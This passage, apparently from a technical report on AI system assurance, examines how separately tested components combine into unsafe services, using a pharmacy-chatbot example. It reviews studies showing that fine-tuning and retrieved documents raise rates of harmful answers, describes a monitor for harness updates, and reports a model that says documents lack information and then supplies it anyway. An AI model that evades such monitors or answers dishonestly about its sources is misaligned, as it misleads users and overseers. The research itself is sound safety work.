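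ε = ½ · Σεⱼ² + √(2 · ln(1/δ) · Σεⱼ²)

For 100 reports with ε = 0.1 each and δ = 1 in a million, this gives 5.8 instead of the simple sum of 10. For four such reports it gives 1.07, which is worse than the simple sum of 0.4, so E would use whichever total is smaller.

Differential privacy suits separate builders unusually well. E can add one number from each supplier without seeing anyone's code, provided it has a reason to believe that the noise is independent. It must also check that the numbers measure the same thing. Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues point out that the classical theorems do not cover all the newer definitions of whose data, or how much of it, the guarantee protects. If C protects a single search while E protects everything a customer has ever asked, E cannot simply add 0.5 and 0.2. And if C publishes another report without telling E, E's total will be too low.

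### Two secure machines that leak when connected

In the 1980s, computer scientists looked for a similar guarantee for military systems that handle both secret and public information. One candidate was *noninterference*, which requires that removing all the secret inputs doesn't change what public users see. That definition works only for machines whose inputs fully determine their outputs. A version for less predictable machines requires that public users can't rule out any sequence of secret inputs from what they see.

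McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, examined whether such conditions survive when systems are connected. A later report that McCullough co-wrote, *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), gives an example with two machines, here called P and Q, in which the second condition does not survive.

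1. P receives secret messages and also sends some of its own, at unpredictable times.
2. At some point P publicly announces "stop". It then announces "odd" or "even", depending on how many secret messages it has received and sent.
3. Q does the same, except that it waits for someone else to say "stop".

Each machine is secure on its own. If P announces "odd", a public user learns nothing about the secret inputs, because P itself may have sent any number of secret messages.

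Once the two machines are connected, P sends its secret messages and its "stop" to Q, and Q sends its secret messages to P. Both machines count every message that passes between them. In this example, they exchange three.

| Secret input from outside | P's count | Q's count | Public announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | Odd, odd |
| One message, to P | 4 | 3 | Even, odd |

If the announcements differ, somebody outside must have sent a secret message, so the public user learns something that neither machine would have revealed alone. The leak is small, but Brackin and colleagues note that designers can combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

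P's own messages had been hiding the number of secret inputs, much as noise hides a person's record in a published statistic. Once Q counts the same messages, a public user can compare the two announcements and cancel out P's messages. The composition theorem for differential privacy avoids this problem by requiring independent noise.

McCullough repaired this with a stronger condition called *restrictiveness*. It requires a machine to accept any input at any time. It also requires that if two states differ only in their secret information, the same public inputs lead to the same possible public outputs from both, and to new states that again differ only in secret information. Q fails this second requirement because a secret message that arrives just before "stop" changes whether Q then outputs "odd" or "even".

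*A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) presents restrictiveness as a property that systems keep when they are connected. The proof follows one output at a time. If P is restrictive, its secret information cannot affect the public part of what it sends to Q. If Q is also restrictive, the secret part cannot change Q's public state. So no step lets secret information into the public announcements. However, the condition excludes some machines, such as Q, that leak nothing when used alone.

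Whether a property survives also depends on how the machines are connected. P and Q send messages both ways, which gives the combined system *feedback*. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives without feedback, and they gave a way of connecting systems that preserves it even with feedback. McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994) lists four security properties that survive when both systems have the property and messages pass only from one to the other. Only two of the four are sure to survive feedback.

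McLean also shows that a builder can break such properties just by removing some of a system's possible behaviours, so an update that makes a component more predictable can make it less secure. For example, if an update stopped P from sending secret messages of its own, every "odd" would reveal that a secret input had arrived.

Questions pass through E's service mostly in one direction, which is encouraging, but the output filter adds feedback whenever it forces another attempt. These conditions are also a problem to apply to language models because they concern which outputs are *possible*, and a language model can produce almost any text with some tiny probability. B's version could satisfy such a condition and still reveal a customer's secret 99% of the time. Differential privacy avoids this problem because it limits the probabilities themselves.

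### Rules that fire only when every condition holds

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, asks the same question about AI systems built from many tools. A rule (S, T) means that a system with every capability in the set S also gains those in T. The *closure* of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is A plus everything gained by applying the rules repeatedly until they add nothing new. A is safe when cl(A) contains nothing from F, the set of forbidden capabilities.

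The proof that safety is not compositional needs three nodes, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden. The only rule is ({u₁, u₂}, {f}).

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, because the rule also needs u₂. So {u₁} is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, for the corresponding reason. So {u₂} is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}. So their union is unsafe.

If every rule had only one condition, joining safe parts would produce a safe system, because the joined system could reach only what one of its parts could already reach alone.

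The missing ibuprofen warning fits this scheme if we treat settings and habits as capabilities:

- *s*: C cuts its leaflets into short passages
- *q*: C's tool returns only five passages
- *b*: B's version answers strictly from its passages
- *r*: D's router sends questions about two drugs to B's version
- *w*: the model receives the dose without the warning
- *f*: the customer receives the dose without the warning (forbidden)

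The two rules are ({s, q}, {w}) and ({w, b, r}, {f}). C's set {s, q} has the closure {s, q, w}, which is safe. B's set {b} and D's set {r} are also safe, as is the combination of any two firms. For example, C and B together reach only {s, q, w, b}, because without *r* the question goes to A's model, which adds the warning from its training. When all three firms join, the first rule adds *w*, the second adds *f*, and the service is unsafe.

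The set {s, q, b, r} is a *minimal unsafe set*, meaning that removing any one member makes it safe. It is also a list of possible repairs, since changing any one of the four would restore the warning.

The theorem proves that joining safe parts can produce an unsafe whole. It does not show how often this happens, or that it happens in a system where no combination of harmless parts leads to anything forbidden. Spera also claims that better component design cannot fix this kind of failure, but the theorem does not support so strong a conclusion, since B could prevent the failure in this example by retraining its version.

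Spera acknowledges that the logic is old. Logicians and computer scientists knew by the 1970s that joint conditions behave this way, and security researchers have long studied attackers who combine harmless permissions into a dangerous one. Spera presents the application to AI agents as the new contribution.

The paper's other theorems need more caution. The theorem that adding capabilities brings diminishing returns is contradicted by the three-node example, where u₁ and u₂ each add one capability alone but add three together. A computer can quickly check whether a set is a minimal unsafe set, although another theorem classes this as computationally hard. The check computes the closure of the set, then the closure again with each member removed in turn. Listing all such sets is hard, because there can be a huge number of them.

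Spera measured how common joint conditions are in 900 records of AI agents using several tools, drawn from two public benchmarks. A program searched the records for steps that needed the results of two or more earlier steps together.

| Benchmark | Share with a joint dependency |
|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 | 47.4% |
| TaskBench | 36.5% |
| Both | 42.6% (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%) |

These are dependencies and don't imply that an accident occurred. In the paper's example, an agent booking a trip needs both a flight and a hotel reservation before it can issue an itinerary, which is a harmless requirement. The figure shows that a dependency model that allows only one condition per rule would misdescribe many ordinary tasks. Spera plans to repeat the analysis on two more benchmarks whose dependencies other researchers have labelled.

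Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, has applied for a patent on the checking method, and has written a companion paper about customer-service AI. These interests are a reason to want independent evidence that the method works in real products, but they do not affect the three-node proof, which readers can check in a minute.

The main obstacle for E is that somebody has to write the rules down first, so they help only against combinations that someone has already thought of. C knows *s* and *q*, B knows *b* and D knows *r*, but nobody knew the rule that connects them until the warning vanished. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tested explicit rules of this kind, such as one against reading sensitive files and then sending data over the internet. With the full set of rules, the system judged all 20 test scenarios correctly. It did substantially worse without the rules about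 combinations and about tools that behave differently from their descriptions.

The closure method also assumes that a rule always fires when its conditions hold. But B's version might omit the warning in 60% of cases, and Spera leaves probabilistic rules as an open problem.

### Testing updates alone and together

An experiment can find a harmful combination without a list of rules. E could test the missing warning with four configurations:

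| Passages | Model | Warning in the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Long | A's model | Yes |
| Short | A's model | Yes |
| Long | B's version | Yes |
| Short | B's version | No |

Neither change removes the warning on its own, so the fault lies in the combination. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, used this design on AI agents that update themselves. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who audited shadow APIs.) An agent's *harness* is everything around its model: its memory, prompts, tools and stored procedures (called skills). Some agents now revise these parts automatically as they gain experience.

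In the paper's example, an update to a prompt adds Bob to a group of authorised people, and an update to memory adds a bank account that the group is allowed to use. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

For each request, Zhang and colleagues ran the agent with neither of two updates, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a pair as eligible only if the agent was safe without either update, and stayed safe and still did its task with each one alone. A failure was a safety violation that occurred only with both updates. They also inspected the agent's actions for evidence that the violation arose from the combination. They did not design any update as an attack.

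| Benchmark | Pairs tested | Eligible | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% |

They then tested triples of updates, running all eight combinations for each triple. A triple was eligible only if the agent passed with none of the updates, with each one alone and with every pair. With all three applied, the agent failed for 15 of 138 eligible triples (10.9%) on AgentDojo and 3 of 578 (0.5%) on Agent Security Bench. Agent-SafetyBench had only nine eligible triples, too few to be useful. Testing every update and every pair would have missed those 18 failures.

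The experiment shows that such failures happen without an attacker. Its failure rates are much less informative, and Zhang and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate how common the failures are. In the 600 AgentDojo tests, ten pairs of updates were each tried on 60 variants of one request, which asks a banking assistant to calculate a refund, so a single bad pair could account for all 22 failures. The 18.2% rate comes from two failures in 11.

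Some of the failures could also be due to chance, because a language model can behave differently each time it runs, and Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs. If every run on Agent Security Bench had a 1.5% chance of a violation, whichever updates were active, about 19 of the 1,243 eligible pairs would fail with both updates even if the updates did not interact. The inspection of the agent's actions gives some protection against mistaking chance for interaction, but running each configuration 20 times would be better. The rate on AgentDojo is harder to attribute to chance.

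All the tests used one model, Qwen3-32B, and one research framework. The same team generated all the updates and could see every part of the harness. The results therefore do not show whether failures are more common when separate firms build the parts and cannot see one another's work, though it would be surprising if they were less common.

Zhang and colleagues also built a monitor that records combinations that might interact, using a smaller language model to decide which are plausible. It checks an action only when every part of a recorded combination is active. The monitor reduced the failures from 22 to 2, from 2 to 0 and from 19 to 1, while checking 20% to 34% of actions. In effect, it automatically drafts Spera's list of joint rules. But it needs access to the agent's memory, prompts and tools together, and in E's service these belong to different firms.

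A comparison method that retests the whole harness after each update left 6, 1 and 5 failures. A retest finds a harmful combination only if one of the test tasks triggers it.

### Why nobody can test every combination

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Zhang and colleagues count the ways to choose items from at least two components. With *d* components and *n* items in each, the number is:

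Σ C(d, k) · nᵏ, for k from 2 to d

Here C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k components out of d. Three components with ten items each give 3 × 10² + 10³ = 1,300 combinations. With 100 items each, there are 1,030,000. The work also recurs with every update. For example, adding one item to one of the three groups of ten creates 120 new combinations.

E's service always uses one version of each part, so E has fewer cases to consider. If each of the five parts (A's model, B's version, C's tool, D's router and E's own code) has four versions, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible services. Testing each service on 2,000 pharmacy questions, at one cent per answer, would cost about $20,000. With ten versions of each part, there would be 100,000 services, and testing them would cost $2 million.

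E can avoid most of this because it runs only one of those services at a time. It needs to test that one, and test it again when a supplier changes something. B has a harder task if it wants to promise every customer that its version is safe with whatever retrieval tool, router and template they use, because it cannot test services that its customers have not built yet.

Software testers often test only enough combinations to cover every *pair* of versions. For five parts with four versions each, 16 well-chosen services are enough, because each service covers ten pairs. This works well for faults that need only two particular versions. If a fault needs three, there is only a one-in-four chance that the 16 services include that combination. The missing warning needs C's short passages, B's training and D's routing rule together, and the 18 triples that Zhang and colleagues found would also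 have passed every pairwise test.

### What 150 incidents can show

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, looked at failures in systems that people were already using. They collected 150 incident reports:

- 97 came from public post-mortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, which developers use to build AI systems.
- 53 came from companies, which supplied them anonymously, and date from January 2024 to December 2025.

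Each incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components, have a documented cause, and either affect users or trigger an alert to the engineer on duty. Paul and Nandy left out incidents with external causes, such as a cloud provider's outage, unless the system's design had made them worse.

Two researchers independently read each report and recorded where the failure began, how it spread and how long it took to detect. They grouped their notes into 23 types of failure in five categories.

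| Where the failure began | Incidents | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | An out-of-date search index |
| Generation | 31 | Invented answers based on irrelevant passages |
| Tools | 29 | One slow tool that holds up everything else |
| Orchestration (the code that coordinates the parts) | 28 | An endless loop of retries |
| Integration | 24 | Data that changes type between two components |

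The researchers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). But they reached that figure after two rounds of reconciling their differences, so it does not show how well two people would agree on first reading.

In 51% of incidents, the system kept producing wrong answers while passing all its routine checks. These failures took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. C's tool is vulnerable to a failure that occurred at one company, where a scheduled job rebuilt the search index with a new embedding model but the system kept converting questions with the old one. The search tool returned irrelevant documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a customer complained.

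The study includes only systems that failed, so it cannot show how often joined systems fail. It also cannot show how many of the 150 failures were compositional, because Paul and Nandy did not require evidence that each part had passed its own tests. A tool that is too slow, for example, might have failed its tests. They do not report how many of the systems contained parts from separate firms.

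One report attributes a failure to a threshold that changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between two programs, making an equality check fail. But both programming languages use a standard number format in which those two figures are the same number, so the failure cannot have happened quite as described.

Zhang and colleagues could establish that each part was acceptable alone, but only in artificial tasks, while Paul and Nandy studied real incidents without such controls. A better study would rerun real incidents, swapping the suspected parts back to their old versions one at a time, as in the four-configuration test of the missing warning. An integrator can do this only if it has kept the old versions or its suppliers still offer them. E can keep its own templates and copies of C's old passages, but once A withdraws a base model, E can no longer run the half of the test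 that needs that model.

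## Whether a test result on a component carries over to the assembled system

Testing the assembled service again after every change is expensive, so E would like to reuse the results its suppliers already have. The argument for doing so is short:

1. The component passed its tests.
2. The component is in the service.
3. So the test result holds in the service.

If the result does hold there, it *carries over*. The argument assumes that the service uses the same component in the same way as the tests did, and E's service breaks that assumption in three ways:

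- **The part is altered.** A tested its base model for harmful answers, but B then fine-tuned it.
- **Its inputs change.** B tested its version on 2,000 pharmacy questions, but without C's passages in the prompt.
- **It receives a selected share of requests.** A and B both tested on questions of every kind, but D's router sends each model only some of them.

Any of these can cause a compositional failure, even if every supplier reported its results honestly.

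### Predicting a fine-tuned model's safety from its base model

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show that harmless training data can make a model less safe. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on two popular collections of ordinary instructions. A policy brief on this work from Stanford's HAI research institute reports that several such collections made models comply with significantly more harmful requests. The two models that the researchers fine-tuned are now obsolete, and researchers have since studied how well a base model's test results predict those of its fine-tuned versions.

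*DataRx* (2026) measures the change with a *safety alignment gap*:

ΔASR = ASR_FT − ASR_Base

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. If the gap in ASR between the fine-tuned model (FT) and the original were always close to zero, E could use A's results as they are. If the gap were large but constant, E could add a fixed correction.

Neither holds for the models that Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (*SafeMERGE*, 2025) fine-tuned on school mathematics and on questions about biomedical research. The table shows what share of answers to harmful requests a safety classifier flagged as unsafe.

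| Model | Original | After mathematics | After biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 5.0% | 27.8% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.3% | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.2% | 22.1% | 20.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 25.3% | 26.0% |

The gap ranges from 6 to 23 percentage points. Fine-tuning can also change how the models rank on safety. Llama-2 was the safest of the four original models and stayed the safest after biomedical training, but after mathematics training both Qwen models were safer. Four models are too few to establish a general pattern, but a customer who chose the safest base model could end up with one of the less safe fine-tuned versions.

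Other results carried over well. On two standard tests, one of instruction following and one of general knowledge, no model lost more than 0.6 points after either kind of training. B could therefore truthfully report that its version is as capable as A's model, but E would learn almost nothing from that about the version's safety.

### Studies that disagree about the same model

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a less alarming pattern. The team fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets, using four adapter settings for each combination (80 runs), and tested them on 1,840 unsafe prompts. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first one or two passes through the training data, then less common. By the fifth pass, the two largest models gave harmful answers about as often as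 before training, the smallest gave them more often, and the fourth, which had started with a high rate, gave them less often.

Djuhera and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two largest models in this study, using the same school mathematics dataset and safety classifier, and found that its harm rate more than doubled. The two teams used different harmful questions and trained the models differently, so there may be no single answer to whether mathematics training makes this model unsafe.

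Some of the changes are measurement errors. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions with one letter, it often answered harmful questions with one letter too. The classifier marked many of these answers as unsafe, although a single letter gives no help in doing harm. Harm scores also vary by chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues (2025) tested 150 saved versions of two base models and found that scores differed between models trained on the same data with the same settings when only the random starting point had changed.

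*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these studies, covering 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones. The models often improved on some safety tests and got worse on others, so E should be wary of any supplier that reports only one safety test.

### What medical fine-tuning did to safety

B's version is a medical model, and the evidence on medical models is just as mixed. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two medical versions of it on high-risk medical questions. The original gave unsafe answers 1.6% of the time, one medical version 4.8%, and the other, UltraMedical, 61.2%. If A's model had scored 1.6%, E could not have told from that score which of the two medical versions B's was more like.

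But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) finds that UltraMedical models were consistently safer than the general models they came from. The medical models Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than their general counterparts, and medical fine-tuning brought no significant safety benefit overall. The two findings about UltraMedical may be compatible, because a model can refuse harmful commands for a robot and still give dangerous answers about medicines. The test with medical questions is more relevant to E.

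Two other studies trained models on data similar to what B might use:

- *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes models trained on 5,000 real message pairs from a booking service's customer support. On average, the share of harmful requests that the models clearly refused fell from 42.6% to single digits. The loss was worst when the messages still contained personal information, which is a reason for B to remove it from customers' questions before training.
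- Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, trained a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions barely changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%, but it refused only 57.5% of harmful requests, down from 87.0%.

Seth and colleagues also trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and general safety tests missed much of the damage. On those tests, refusals of harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts designed to elicit unfair lending, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that showed bias, for example by citing an applicant's sex or religion, rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The lending percentages would all fit a test with 24 prompts. If so, the rise in biased answers, from 16 to 23, is better evidence of damage than the fall in refusals, from two to none.

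A base model's developer cannot do this testing for everyone who builds on the model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 public derivatives of four small base models. Whoever fine-tunes the model therefore has to do the testing, and a base model's good result is at most a reason to start with that model.

### Restoring safety by merging

A builder can also try to undo the damage. *Merging* combines the weights of two models that share a base, often by averaging them. Djuhera and colleagues' method, SafeMERGE, combines a fine-tuned adapter with a second adapter trained to respond safely to harmful requests. It changes only the layers (the successive stages of the model's calculation) where fine-tuning seems to have done damage:

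1. For each layer, subtract the weights of the model before safety training from its weights afterwards. The result, V, stands for the changes that made the model safe.
2. Let ΔW_f be the change that fine-tuning made to the layer. Project it onto V using the matrix C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V.
3. Calculate ρ = cos(ΔW_f, CΔW_f), which is close to 1 when the change and its projection point the same way.
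4. If ρ is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, replace the change with αΔW_f + (1 − α)ΔW_s. Here ΔW_s is the safe adapter's change to that layer and α sets the mix. Otherwise, leave the layer alone.

After biomedical training, this lowered Llama-3.1's rate of unsafe answers from 23.5% to 9.1%, below the original model's 11.3%, while accuracy on the biomedical questions stayed at 79%. Harm fell in all eight combinations of model and dataset, and in six it ended below the original model's level.

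Less selective merging can make a model less accurate at its task. One method that adjusted the whole model cut Llama-2's unsafe answers from 12.5% to 5.8%, but the model's biomedical accuracy fell from 72.6% to 57.1%, close to where it had been before training. TIES, another way of combining the adapters, worked for Llama-2 on mathematics but failed in the other settings that Djuhera and colleagues describe.

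Seth and colleagues tried selective merging on their clinical model, with weaker results. Refusals rose from 57.5% to 72.0%, short of the original 87.0%. When they instead added a safety correction to the weights at full strength, refusals fell to 13.5% and the exam score to 20.7%. Because merging also alters the model, the merged model needs testing as much as the fine-tuned one did.

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason why such repairs fall short. In five open models, they found that safety was highly entangled with the models' general learning, so no separate set of directions in the weights held it. If so, V contains much besides safety, which limits what a method that relies on V can do.

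B could not run SafeMERGE itself, because the method requires A's private weights. A could run it, but would need B's pharmacy questions to check that the repaired version still answers them well. B's simplest option is to add examples of safe answers to its training data. In Djuhera and colleagues' tests with biomedical questions, this cut unsafe answers from 23.5% to 11.8% for Llama-3.1, but only from 12.5% to 12.2% for Llama-2.

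### Safe documents and unsafe answers

Even an unaltered model can behave differently when its prompts change. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, both with and without the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. When given the paragraphs, the models had to use them to answer. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without the paragraphs and 9.2% of the time with them.

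An and colleagues checked whether dangerous information in the paragraphs could explain the unsafe answers. They had two language models judge the paragraphs, and called a set of five unsafe if both judges flagged at least one paragraph in it. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The table shows how often some of the models gave unsafe answers.

| Model | Alone | With safe documents | With unsafe documents |
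|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Llama-3-8B's overall rate is the average of its two rates with documents, weighted by how often each kind of set came up:

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%

The safe sets contribute about 7.5 of the 9.2 points, so C would remove only a small part of the problem by checking every leaflet for dangerous content. Even a perfect filter that replaced every unsafe set with a safe one would lower the rate only to about 7.9%.

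An and colleagues examined samples of these answers and found that the model sometimes put harmless information to a harmful use, as when it turned a document about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. It also often added knowledge from its training, despite the instruction to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, does not prepare a model to summarise sources.

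Nine of the 11 models became less safe when given safe documents, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely changed. Gemma-7B's improvement is misleading because it came partly from the model being bad at using documents. In a separate test with documents, it refused 22% of harmless questions.

### Separating the topic from the answer

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested the finding with more control over the documents. They used a language model to write harmful questions from Wikipedia articles, so they knew which article held each answer. They asked five models 346 questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic that lacked it, and random documents on harmless topics. They counted a response as unsafe if at least two of three classifiers flagged it.

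The first four columns of numbers in the table show how often each model correctly answered a harmful question. Correctness is related to harm but is not the same, since a correct description of a historical crime, for example, may not be harmful. The last column compares the rate of unsafe answers with the rate for the model alone.

| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random | Unsafe answers with same-topic documents |
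|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% | About the same or lower |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% | About the same or lower |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% | About the same or lower |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% | Slightly higher, but still very low |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% | Clearly higher |

The studies agree that a model's safety results without documents do not carry over to a service that retrieves them. All five models gave the most unsafe answers when the documents included the answer. The studies mostly agree that the models that are safest alone tend to be the safest with documents. Qwen is an exception. It was the third safest alone but the least safe with documents that were on topic or included the answer.

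The two studies differ on how common the problem is when the documents don't contain the answer. An and colleagues saw unsafe answers increase in most models with safe documents, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser saw a clear increase only in Qwen. In one example, Qwen wrote that the documents did not contain the requested information, then supplied it from its training, a behaviour An and colleagues had also described.

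The two studies had no models in common, which may explain some of the disagreement. They also defined the document sets differently. An and colleagues counted a set as safe unless both judges flagged the same paragraph, so some "safe" sets may have contained answers that a judge missed. If so, their 7.9% overstates the effect of harmless documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser instead left out the article with the answer.

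Random documents led to the safest behaviour, so a longer prompt alone does not cause the problem. But many models refused in that condition because the documents lacked the information, rather than because the request was dangerous. Those refusals would disappear once somebody added the right document. For example, if B's version declines to discuss a dangerous drug combination only because no leaflet mentions it, C could end that refusal by adding a leaflet that does.

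E should not apply either study's percentages to its own service. Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded medical advice and ran each test once, on small open models without a commercial service's filters. Their three classifiers agreed only moderately, and for financial crimes one flagged 0.8% of answers and another 23.0%. Neither study measured missing warnings. The four conditions are more useful to E than the percentages, because documents that give the dose without the warning are what C's short passages produced.

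### Error rates on the questions a model receives

A router does not alter a model or its prompts, but it decides which questions the model receives. Let s_A and s_B be the shares of questions that D's router sends to A's model and B's version, and let e_A and e_B be their error rates *on those questions*. The service's error rate is:

s_A × e_A + s_B × e_B

It is easy to put the suppliers' overall error rates into this formula by mistake. Suppose dosage questions make up 10% of traffic, and the models have these error rates:

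| Model | Ordinary questions | Dosage questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| B's version | 1% | 11% | 2% |

The router sends every dosage question to B's version, perhaps because B specialises in medicines, and everything else to A's model. For 10,000 questions:

1. A's model receives 9,000 ordinary questions and gets 1% of them wrong, which is 90 errors.
2. From B's overall rate of 2%, E expects 20 errors on the 1,000 dosage questions. It predicts 110 errors in total, or 1.1%.
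3. B's version actually gets 11% of the dosage questions wrong, which is 110 errors. The total is 200, or 2.0%.

The service makes nearly twice as many errors as E predicted, and twice as many as A's model would have made alone, even though both suppliers' overall figures were correct. Selection could also have helped, since a version that was weak in general but excellent on dosage would do better behind this router than its overall error rate suggests.

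If B reported its results by type of question, E could avoid the mistake without new tests. But the router might also select among questions of the same type. If it sent only complicated dosage questions to B's version, such as those about children or kidney disease, even the 11% could be too low.

### Comparing a router with the best single model

D might tell E that its router is safer than the best single model. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) shows that this can be true or false of the same router, depending on how the tester chose that model. A tester could pick the model that did best on the test questions, but a customer doesn't know which questions will come, so they have to choose a model based on past questions and keep using it.

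Bhatti and Vaddina used published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They trained routers on some categories and tested them on others, to simulate a change in what people ask. For smaller sets of models, they averaged the results over 200 random draws. The table shows the share of requests that led to harmful output.

| Models to choose from | Best model, chosen on the test requests | Router | Best model, chosen on earlier requests |
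|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 22.3% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 18.1% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 13.9% | 16.2% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 8.2% | 11.3% |

In every comparison, the router performed better than the model a customer could have chosen but worse than the model chosen in hindsight. With all 44 models available, at least one model had a perfect record for each group of test requests, so no router could have beaten the hindsight choice.

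The result also depends on whether the test includes new kinds of request. When Bhatti and Vaddina split the requests at random, the router had seen every category in training, and on average it beat even the hindsight choice. Hindsight was then worth only 0.3 to 3 percentage points, compared with 4 to 11 when the test categories were new. D could therefore get a favourable result by testing its router on the kinds of request used to train it.

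On new categories, the router had mostly stopped choosing between models and sent every request to the same one. Its wins over the customer's choice came almost entirely from picking a better fixed model, which accounted for 98% of its average advantage when it had two models to choose from and all of it when it had more. So a router that has proved useful on familiar questions may do no real routing on unfamiliar ones.

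The benefit of hindsight varies a lot. Only three of the seven safety datasets Bhatti and Vaddina examined passed a statistical test they had set in advance. In the main dataset, 100 of the 393 requests concern copyright. Without them, the extra benefit of hindsight on new categories, for two models, falls from 4.1 points to 1.1. Hindsight adds 11.3 points with all 44 models if either of two automatic judges can mark an answer as harmful, but only 1.2 if one of them decides alone. Choosing the best model in hindsight made no difference on another team's routing benchmark with its full set of 20 models.

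A model with a low rate of harm can also refuse too many harmless requests. The least harmful of the 44 models refused them 1.62 times as often as the median model. If E chose a router or model only for its low rate of harm, E might turn away many customers with ordinary questions about ibuprofen.

### When E can reuse a result, and the cheapest retest

E can reuse a supplier's result if nothing relevant has changed since the test, or if E can correct for what has changed. The table shows what this requires in each case. The costs assume one cent per answer, as before, and exclude time spent judging the answers.

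| What changed | E can reuse the result if | Cheapest retest |
|---|---|---|
| The part itself | The weights and settings are the ones the supplier tested | Put the same 1,000 questions to the old and new versions and compare the answers: $20 |
| The inputs | The tests used E's template and passages like the ones C returns | Put 200 logged questions to the model twice, with C's passages as returned and with a key warning removed: $4 |
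| The share of requests | The error rate is the same for every kind of question, or E knows it for the questions the router sends | Judge 500 answers already in E's log, separately for each model: no new answers needed |

When testing an altered part, E should use its own pharmacy questions before any general safety test, since most of the damage to the loan model did not show up in its general results. A pharmacist should read a sample of the answers, because automatic judges can wrongly label nonsense as harmful. If B trains a new version on the same data, E has to repeat the comparison, since the random starting point alone can change the result.

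The retest with a warning removed would have exposed the ibuprofen problem before C shortened its passages. E would have seen that B's version omits a warning whenever the warning is missing from the passages it is given, and could have agreed a fix with B or C in time.

Judging logged answers covers all three changes at once, because the log records what the assembled service did with real questions, but it can't cover questions nobody has asked yet. Before E starts answering questions about insulin, for example, D could retrain a copy of its router without questions about another class of medicines, such as blood thinners, and test it on those. If the copy does much worse on blood thinners than the current router, E should expect similar trouble with insulin, and could send all insulin questions to a pharmacist until it has enough answers to judge.

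## Contracts and failure rates: deriving a bound for the whole

E could not reuse B's result on 2,000 pharmacy questions because B had left C's passages out of the prompts. B could have prevented the problem by stating when its result holds. A contract states this by pairing an *assumption* about a component's surroundings with a *guarantee* about what the component does when the assumption is true. If C's guarantee makes B's assumption true, E can combine the two contracts and draw a conclusion about both components without knowing how either works internally.

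### What a contract commits a supplier to

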